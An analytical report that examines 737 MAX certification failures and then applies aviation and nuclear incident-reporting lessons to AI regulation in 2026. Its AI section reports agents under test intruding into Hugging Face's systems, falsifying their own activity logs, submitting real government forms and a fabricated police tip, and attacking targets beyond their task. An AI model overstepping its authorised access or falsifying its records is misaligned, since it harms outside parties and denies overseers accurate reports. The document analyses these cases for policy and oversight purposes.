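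There is a good argument for amending certificates, since a wing that has flown safely for decades is better proven than a new one and pilots can move between versions with little retraining. But someone has to work out what else each change affects, much as a reactor's owner must when deciding which changes need the NRC's approval. On the MAX, bigger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that depended on an existing sensor and on how pilots would react if that sensor failed.

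The FAA also relies on the manufacturer's own staff. Boeing has a unit of employees who act for the FAA when they approve a test or document. The FAA decides which findings to delegate to them and which to make itself. *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that Boeing's engineers did most of the work of showing that the MAX met the rules.

### What MCAS did, and how it grew

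The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and farther forward. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is high, they tend to push the nose up. This would have reduced the force pilots needed on the control column as the aircraft approached a stall, but FAA rules require that force to keep increasing. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

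In 2016, during flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which it could act | High | High and low |
| What activated it | A high angle of attack and a high g-force | A high angle of attack |
| Largest stabilizer movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Air pushes less strongly on the tail at low speed, so MCAS had to move the stabilizer further to have the same effect. Removing the g-force condition also removed a safeguard, because under the original design a false angle-of-attack reading alone would not have activated MCAS.

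The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so this design was acceptable only if a false activation would not be catastrophic. According to the inspector general, quoted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020), MCAS could rely on one sensor because Boeing had not assessed the risk as catastrophic.

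That judgement depended on how pilots would respond. A false activation would resemble a runaway stabilizer, a known fault in which the stabilizer moves without a command. Pilots can stop it with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. FAA guidance assumed that they would recognise the fault and react within four seconds.

Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic." The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is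 often harsh, but it draws on Boeing's own documents.

Airline pilots were even less prepared than the test pilot, because they did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training, with the FAA's agreement.

### Where the assessment stopped describing the aircraft

In December 2018 Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it contained these admissions:

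- The table of hazards still gave the preliminary limit on MCAS's authority, not the limit in the certified design.
- Engineers had finished their analysis of single and multiple failures before the redesign, and had decided not to repeat it.
- They had identified a false angle-of-attack signal as a possible failure but, relying on engineering judgement, had not analysed it.
- They had assumed that repeated false activations would be no worse than one.

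After the 2016 redesign, the assessment therefore no longer described the aircraft. The FAA could review the documents without error and still approve a weaker MCAS than the one on the aircraft.

The last two errors did not depend on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, so updating the table would not have been enough. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor reading was still high, pushed the nose down again. Repeated activations were worse than one unless the pilot completely reversed each stabilizer movement before the next, because the movements added up.

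News of the redesign did not reach everyone at the FAA who needed it. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the greater authority, but key certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the change. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

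Experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise. According to their report, as quoted by Reuters, MCAS was not evaluated as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA.

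Boeing nevertheless concluded in its presentation that it had broken no rule. A draft FAA review from February 2019 also found no noncompliance. If both were right, a manufacturer could follow the rules even though its main safety analysis described an earlier version of the aircraft, which would be more worrying than one company cheating.

### The flight before the crash

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished one that read about 21 degrees too high. Investigators later rejected photographs that supposedly documented the repair, because they showed a different airplane.

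On the evening flight to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches. They regained control and completed the flight.

This near miss could have warned the next crew. The captain recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stabilizer's movements or the switches that had stopped them. The NRC's account of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse likewise left out the detail that other crews most needed.

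The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610. The sensor was still giving false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A diver died during the recovery.

### Fifteen predicted accidents

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer. It did not mention MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the system a few days later.

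The FAA then used its standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, to estimate the danger to the rest of the fleet. The analysis is dated 3 December, and a review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December. It had these main inputs:

- The fleet would eventually have 4,800 aircraft.
- It would fly for 30 years, according to the House committee. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45.
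- One crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation.
- Each crash would kill everybody on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

The result was a projected 15.4 fatal accidents and 2,921 deaths if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* explains that a result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least a directive. The accident figure was 770 times that threshold, but the FAA had already issued its directive.

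The FAA had decided that Boeing must change the design, and expected the new software by July 2019. In late November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software might take about six weeks. Until it was ready, the FAA relied on the directive. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's investigators that pilots are "part of the system" and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things.

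The estimate looks less alarming over so short a period. Spreading 15.4 accidents evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years gives each aircraft about one chance in 9,400 of crashing in a year. At that rate, a fleet of 400 would have about a 3% chance of another accident in the eight months from December to July. That is still a high risk to accept knowingly with an airliner, but it helps to explain why officials thought they could wait.

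The 3% depends almost entirely on the assumption about pilots. If everything else stays the same, the expected number of accidents is proportional to the share of crews who fail:

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Accidents over the fleet's life | Chance of an accident before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 76% |

The little evidence available in December pointed towards the lower rows. Two airline crews were known to have faced a false activation. One had crashed, and the other had recovered with the help of a third pilot. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%. This comparison is a little unfair to the FAA, since it was doing the analysis only because a crew had failed, and neither crew had seen the directive. Even so, the FAA had reason to try a range of values, and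 Boeing's simulator result would have been another reason if the FAA had known about it.

The FAA may have estimated how often sensors would fail much more accurately than how crews would respond. If it multiplied the number of false activations by the share of crews who fail, then 15.4 accidents correspond to about 1,540 false activations, or one every 94 aircraft-years. Between the two crashes, the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and accumulated roughly 110 aircraft-years. The FAA's figures therefore imply about one false activation in that period, and one is known to have occurred. A single event cannot confirm a rate, but it suggests that the FAA's mistake was in predicting how crews would respond.

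The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) reviewed the FAA's method for Congress. The FAA refused to discuss its MAX analysis with the expert reviewers, so they did not assess it. They recommended that the agency account for uncertainty in its inputs, study how crews really perform, and have important analyses independently reviewed. According to The Columbian, they also suggested the NRC's probabilistic risk assessment as a model, and the FAA had only one recognised expert in its own method.

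Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told the newspaper that the method "takes something that’s really qualitative and makes it look quantitative." For a different analysis, he had once asked several FAA pilots how likely crews were to respond wrongly to a fault. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on one in 100.

A better method would have helped only if the decision-makers saw the result. Bahrami said that he did not know the details of the MAX analysis, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known about the analysis. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off."

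### The second crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left angle-of-attack sensor began to give false readings. MCAS activated four times. The crew used the cutout switches, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabilizer's manual wheel. After they apparently switched the electric power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

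By 12 March, China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The FAA said that evening that its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. According to AVweb's summary of a later inspector general's review, the FAA's delay was partly because the first flight data were too crude to compare closely with those from the Lion Air flight, and early information about the aircraft's configuration suggested that MCAS might not have been involved.

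On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami the two flight paths overlaid. It also reported that investigators at the crash site had found a part showing that the wing flaps were up. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, so the finding removed the main reason for doubt. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

The foreign regulators had less information about MCAS than the FAA but acted sooner, because they did not wait for proof that the crashes had the same cause. Waiting is reasonable when a crash has many possible causes, but the FAA already knew of a defect that could bring down another MAX and had accepted that risk on the assumption that pilots would cope. A second crash soon after take-off was a strong reason to doubt that assumption, even before anyone could confirm the cause.

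By then the accident count alone was also strong evidence that the MAX was more dangerous than its predecessor, but only after 346 people had died. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives unofficial industry estimates of about two catastrophic accidents per million flights for the MAX, against one fatal crash per 10 million for the previous 737. At the older rate, an aircraft model would have two or more crashes in its first million flights only about one time in 200.

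### What Boeing had to change

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA worked with Boeing, foreign regulators and independent panels, and identified seven safety issues, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Boeing submitted new software that used both flight control computers at once, and the FAA tested how it behaved when things failed. On 18 November 2020 the agency allowed the MAX to return to service under these main conditions:

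- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree.
- It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.
- Pilots train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.
- Airlines install the new software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers before returning each aircraft to service.

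The first two changes matter most because the aircraft no longer depends on pilots reacting quickly to one bad sensor. Its safety therefore relies less on the FAA's second round of pilot reaction tests, and there are doubts about how those were run. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests of how fast pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

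### The law of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions correspond to what had gone wrong. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command, and must report later changes to such systems. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA must also approve the individual members of a manufacturer's delegated unit, and can fine a company whose managers interfere with their work.

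The first requirement would probably have helped most. If an FAA engineer had known that MCAS could move the stabilizer four times as far as the hazard table stated, they would have had an obvious reason to ask for a new assessment.

### Should manufacturers approve their own work?

The practical case for delegation is that the FAA could not do all the work itself. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft best, and delegating tasks such as checking seat fittings leaves FAA engineers more time for flight controls. In January 2020 an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the system and concluded that certifying the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer.

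Critics mostly accept that the FAA must delegate some work but object to how it supervises it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the international review found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff. The review also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In 2021 the inspector general reported that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the delegated staff were independent enough of the company, according to an audit quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

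The case for delegation is much stronger for routine findings than for those where a particular answer would cost the company a lot of money. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. It therefore had a direct financial interest in concluding that MCAS hardly affected pilots, so the FAA needed its own people to examine that question.

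Abolishing delegation would not have prevented everything that went wrong. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful MCAS, but that information did not reach their colleagues in the agency. FAA analysts also chose the figure of one crew in 100.

The FAA still delegates work to Boeing, but supervises it more closely. It took back the final safety approval of each newly built MAX in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue some of these approvals again, in alternate weeks. A few months earlier it had renewed, for three years, Boeing's overall authority to act on its behalf.

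The 2020 law also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding hazards, assessing their risk and checking that the remedies work. The FAA issued the rule in 2024, and existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply fully. Such a system should require a company to reassess a hazard when the design changes, but its value depends on whether employees report problems and managers act on them. An expert panel created by the law reported to the FAA in 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It made 53 recommendations and found that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had different views of the company's safety culture.

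Boeing had been running a voluntary safety management system for about three years when, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to Grassley (2024). The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts that held the panel in place and had not put them back. Boeing had no record of the removal.

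## Artificial intelligence in 2026: near-miss reporting and staged release applied to a new technology

In 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly accessed external computer systems without authorisation. An agent is an AI model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and take many steps without a person directing each one. In the best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later disclosed other cases, as did its competitors Anthropic, Google and Meta.

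Reactor owners know which failures to report, to whom and by when, but AI developers in 2026 had only a few such rules, most of them new. In its slides from a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, distinguishes two activities that aviation also keeps separate. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body about a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A reactor owner's event report is an example of incident reporting, while a pilot's report to NASA is closer to information sharing.

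### Which events developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. One penalty would therefore be less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

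The Act counts these events as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The Act reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage.
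- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls.

Deception by an AI model is the only kind of near miss that California's rule covers, because every other kind of incident must involve harm to qualify. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

New York's legislature passed a wider definition in the RAISE Act in 2025. It covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Amendments in 2026 largely replaced this definition with wording close to California's, although New York developers will have only 72 hours to report. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

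The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Signatories to an accompanying voluntary code of practice also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

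| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay, with fixed deadlines in the code |
| Near misses | Excluded, apart from some deception | Mostly excluded since the amendments | Outside the Act's definition, but the code covers some security breaches |
| Internal testing | Deception excluded if the test was designed to provoke it | Similar to California | The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but the Commission applies some duties from the start of training |

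### The Hugging Face intrusion under these rules

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it would not have made OpenAI investigate any sooner. No rule in the table covers a victim that does not develop large models.

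At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most items in the definition clearly did not apply, because nobody was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion. The item on deception is less clear. Later that month, the AI research organisation METR reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The exemption for tests does not obviously apply, because the agents were in a cybersecurity test, not one designed to provoke deception. But the state could still have concluded that the falsified logs did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

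The intrusion was an actual breach for Hugging Face, but a near miss compared with the deaths and billion-dollar losses in California's definition. The state's rule was not written to collect reports of near misses.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the intrusion it asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes a statement in which the company says the law should require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security. Monitoring is necessary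 because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed, but monitoring alone would not inform the state of the results.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, possibly because it had signed the code of practice in 2025, or possibly out of caution. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September by the AI policy think tank GovAI, points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

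An outside investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to one. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

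The NTSB's investigation of the Washington collision would have been far less useful under similar terms. If the FAA could have limited the board to the last few weeks of flights and ruled out questions about the FAA's own conduct, the report would have covered the helicopter crew's mistake but not the FAA's failure to move the route. METR and Redwood still produced findings that other developers can use, but outsiders cannot tell from them why OpenAI did not act on what it saw in May. California's attorney general has since opened his own investigation.

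### An exchange modelled on NASA's

Other developers could learn from incidents without waiting for a law. On 4 August, members of a new industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, asked for comments on a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The original announcement, Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), describes it as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. The foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of voluntary, confidential reporting, according to Digital Magazin's *SAFE Working Group*.

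SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting. Hugging Face helped design the reporting system within weeks of being the subject of a report.

| | NASA's system | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | Mainly organisations |
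| Who receives reports | A research agency that cannot punish the reporter | An alliance of companies |
| Is reporting voluntary? | Yes | Joining is voluntary, but members would have to disclose certain events |
| What happens next | Analysts code the report and alert whoever can fix the hazard | Reviewers analyse the event and notify those affected |
| Legal protection | The FAA cannot use reports in enforcement and waives some penalties | None that binds a regulator or court |

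Some of the differences favour SAFE. NASA's analysts cannot investigate beyond a telephone call to the reporter. SAFE's reviewers would examine the model, its safeguards, the tools it used, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Under the draft, they would consider whether a cloud or evaluation company had undermined a control the developer relied on. Members would turn recurring failures into tests and detection rules that others could run on their own systems. A tested rule is easier to adopt than the written advice pilots received in newsletters.

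SAFE's disclosure rule makes it more like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations than like NASA's system. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records of them. The nuclear institute could enforce such an obligation through its inspections and grades. SAFE would need similar pressure, or a member could keep quiet about an embarrassing incident.

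Who receives the reports also matters, as the FAA found in 1975 when pilots distrusted the reporting scheme it ran. An AI company may worry less about a regulator than about revealing its failures to competitors and customers. The alliance's move under the Linux Foundation on 2 September should help, because the foundation does not sell AI models.

A private exchange cannot offer the protection that the FAA gives pilots. It can promise not to publish a report, but it cannot waive a government penalty or guarantee that a court will never order it to hand the report over. The records that SAFE wants members to keep (prompts, logs, credentials, approvals and a complete timeline) would also be useful to a lawyer suing a member company.

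California's Act requires developers to provide an internal channel for safety concerns and forbids them to retaliate against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks. It less clearly protects an engineer who reports a minor failure of a test network, although pilots report thousands of similarly minor events to NASA.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants governments to require much of what SAFE would leave to agreement. Most of its recommendations have a counterpart in the older industries.

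| Recommendation | Closest practice in aviation or nuclear power | Position in AI by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Reactor owners must report specified failures that did no damage | Federal agencies have defined a near miss, but reporting is voluntary |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Makers of twins seeking early ETOPS approval must report problems found in development | OpenAI supports mandatory monitoring in California |
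| Require independent investigation of serious events | The NTSB investigates accidents and chooses its own questions | Developers decide whether to admit outsiders, and on what terms |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | Most aircraft broadcast their identity and position | OpenAI took days to link the July intrusion to its tests |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Airliners carry flight recorders | Federal agencies have published a voluntary list |
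| Try out a safe harbour for candid, early reports | The FAA waives some penalties for pilots who report within 10 days | No equivalent in the state or EU rules |
| Require repairs, check them and share the lessons | The nuclear institute's teams check whether plants have acted | SAFE would share lessons among its members |

Aviation is a weak precedent for mandatory near-miss reporting, because pilots report near misses voluntarily and the FAA could hardly punish someone for not reporting an event that nobody else saw. At nuclear reactors, the NRC's resident inspectors help enforce the reporting rule. An AI developer's logs may record a near miss in more detail than cockpit equipment does, but no government inspector is on site to read them. Without inspectors, a mandatory rule would depend heavily on the developer's honesty and on how hard it looked for near misses.

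A reporting requirement could even discourage monitoring, because a developer that must report whatever it discovers, and may suffer for it, can reduce its reports by monitoring less. GovAI's safe harbour would reduce that incentive, and so would the compulsory monitoring that OpenAI has proposed. The two work better together, because immunity alone doesn't ensure that a company checks its logs, and a company required to check them still has a reason to play down what it finds if it fears prosecution.

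### The federal demands of October

Federal officials became involved after Anthropic disclosed more incidents. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) writes that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the matter itself.

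The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just created, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for doing so. Until that process exists, developers have been told to report but have no settled definition of what to report. The White House's demand is also not a statute, and it is unclear whether a company that ignored it would be breaking the law.

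On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for developers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. A near miss is an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one.

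Under this definition, an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been a control incident, and the visa applications probably would have been too. If an agent found an open connection out of its test network and a monitor stopped it before it used the connection, that would presumably be a near miss, but California would not require a report of it.

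The definition leaves out agents that misbehave because an outsider has tricked them, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The agencies treat such actions as instructed. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The distinction makes sense because a developer fixes the two problems differently, but a company whose records an agent has deleted will want to know in either case. NIST is considering a wider revision of its guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

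The same opinion piece counts roughly 30 cases that the four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its author's own tally is over 80, but he sells security services and so has an interest in a high number. Neither figure comes with the number of agent runs, which is needed to calculate a rate.

His examples of delay are more useful. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company took 72 days to detect it. Hoefer reports that Anthropic told the police in early October, and that they criticised the delay. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach from May. If Anthropic had been given 15 days from discovery to report the false tip, it could have met the deadline and still told the police almost three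 months after the tip, so most of the improvement would have to come from faster detection.

Several of the ten practices are about detection. The agencies advise developers to define what each agent may do, to monitor the network and the host computer as well as the model's output, and to keep agents from interfering with the logs. They also recommend channels through which outsiders, such as a company in Hugging Face's position, can report problems.

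The advice on evidence goes beyond what air crash investigators would need, since they may have to interpret a damaged flight recorder but do not have to check whether it altered its own data. Developers should have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from outside the family that caused the incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this might be necessary because the training of some models rewards them for misleading testers and investigators, and no reliable method yet prevents it. METR had already found falsified logs in the OpenAI case.

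If a developer trains a model by penalising only the misconduct its monitor catches, the training may favour misconduct the monitor misses. The agencies therefore advise against any recovery procedure that would make later misconduct harder to detect.

### Objections to reporting

The most serious objection is that honest reporting could expose a company to legal action. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details would help other developers prevent the next incident, but they would also help a prosecutor or plaintiff. National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay legally privileged. This advice is sensible for a company but bad for everyone else, because other developers may never read a privileged report.

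The FAA could easily waive some penalties because a pilot's altitude error usually harms nobody. AI incidents often have a victim, and a legislature could not fairly waive Hugging Face's right to compensation to encourage OpenAI to report incidents. A narrower bargain seems possible, in which the government promises not to use a promptly filed report as evidence for a fine. Victims could still seek compensation, and the promise would exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, as the FAA's does.

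Developers also worry that reports will expose security weaknesses. A full account of how an agent left a test network could help someone else do the same on purpose. Keeping reports confidential addresses most of this concern. The federal agencies tell developers to patch or report the weaknesses an agent has exploited, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that the state takes incident reports confidentially. SB 53 also exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to the bill text reproduced by Sidley, a law firm.

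Secrecy is a drawback here, as it was at the nuclear institute, because outsiders cannot check whether the state is acting on the reports it receives. The Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature and governor, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. If very few events meet the threshold, that summary will contain little. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

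The federal practices would burden developers by having them preserve model weights, intermediate versions, reasoning records and actions that a safeguard blocked. National Law Review notes that this may conflict with privacy rules and with companies' schedules for deleting data. The agencies limit the advice to what an investigation needs, and they allow one risk assessment to cover several training runs. California's emergency office defended its reporting threshold by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

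That defence has some force. The FAA had plenty of data at Washington and still failed to act on it, so a government office with many reports of minor AI events might do no better. Reactor analysts deal with this by scoring events and setting aside those below a threshold. The federal agencies recommend severity scoring too, but each developer would have to invent its own scale, and two developers might score the same event differently. Matias and Zhang argue that disclosure will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents.

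They also think the rules cover too few companies. A threshold based on computing power does not reflect how much freedom an agent has or what it can access, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot see what other people's agents do with them. They recommend collecting reports from everyone who supplies or deploys a model. This would increase the reporting burden, so they also want reporting to become easier.

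A company that operates in several places could avoid reporting the same event more than once. Under the statute as published by Counsel Stack, California may accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance if the federal reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than its own. October's voluntary practices have a wider definition than California's, but they probably would not qualify because they do not require anyone to report.

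### Staged release: who sets the test and who judges it

Reporting helps after something has gone wrong. Developers also limit what a model may do until they have evidence that it is safe enough, much as the FAA limited how far from an airport a twin-engine plane could fly, although developers write most of the limits themselves.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess risk thresholds and what safeguards they apply. They must review it every year and publish a summary of their safety assessments before deploying a new model. The state can penalise a company that makes materially false statements about its compliance, but it does not choose the thresholds or approve the release.

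The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A model that reaches "high" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. A staff group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity.

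Reaching a threshold does not mean that a model has failed. OpenAI strengthened its controls and began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations two days later. The version for the public refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. This rollout is gradual, but it leaves little time for evidence from one group of users to affect the decision about the next. Airlines normally had to wait a year between steps. The restriction on hacking is closer to staged certification, because OpenAI intends to relax it separately.

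Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Astra before its release. The Next Web reported on 28 September that, with OpenAI's filters for hacking switched off, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. An older OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. Rarer behaviour takes more runs to find. If runs are independent, a tester needs nine for a 95% chance of seeing such an attack at least once from Astra, 47 from the older model, and about 3,000 from a model that does it in one run in 1,000. The institute can publish such a result or advise the company, but it does not license models.

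In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved a release because of its own tests. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Decision | Who sets the test? | Who judges the result? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | It reached the critical level, and OpenAI released it with restrictions |
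| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | It failed, and OpenAI shelved the release |
| Restarting agents after an incident | The developer, with voluntary federal advice | The developer's leaders | Practices published in October |
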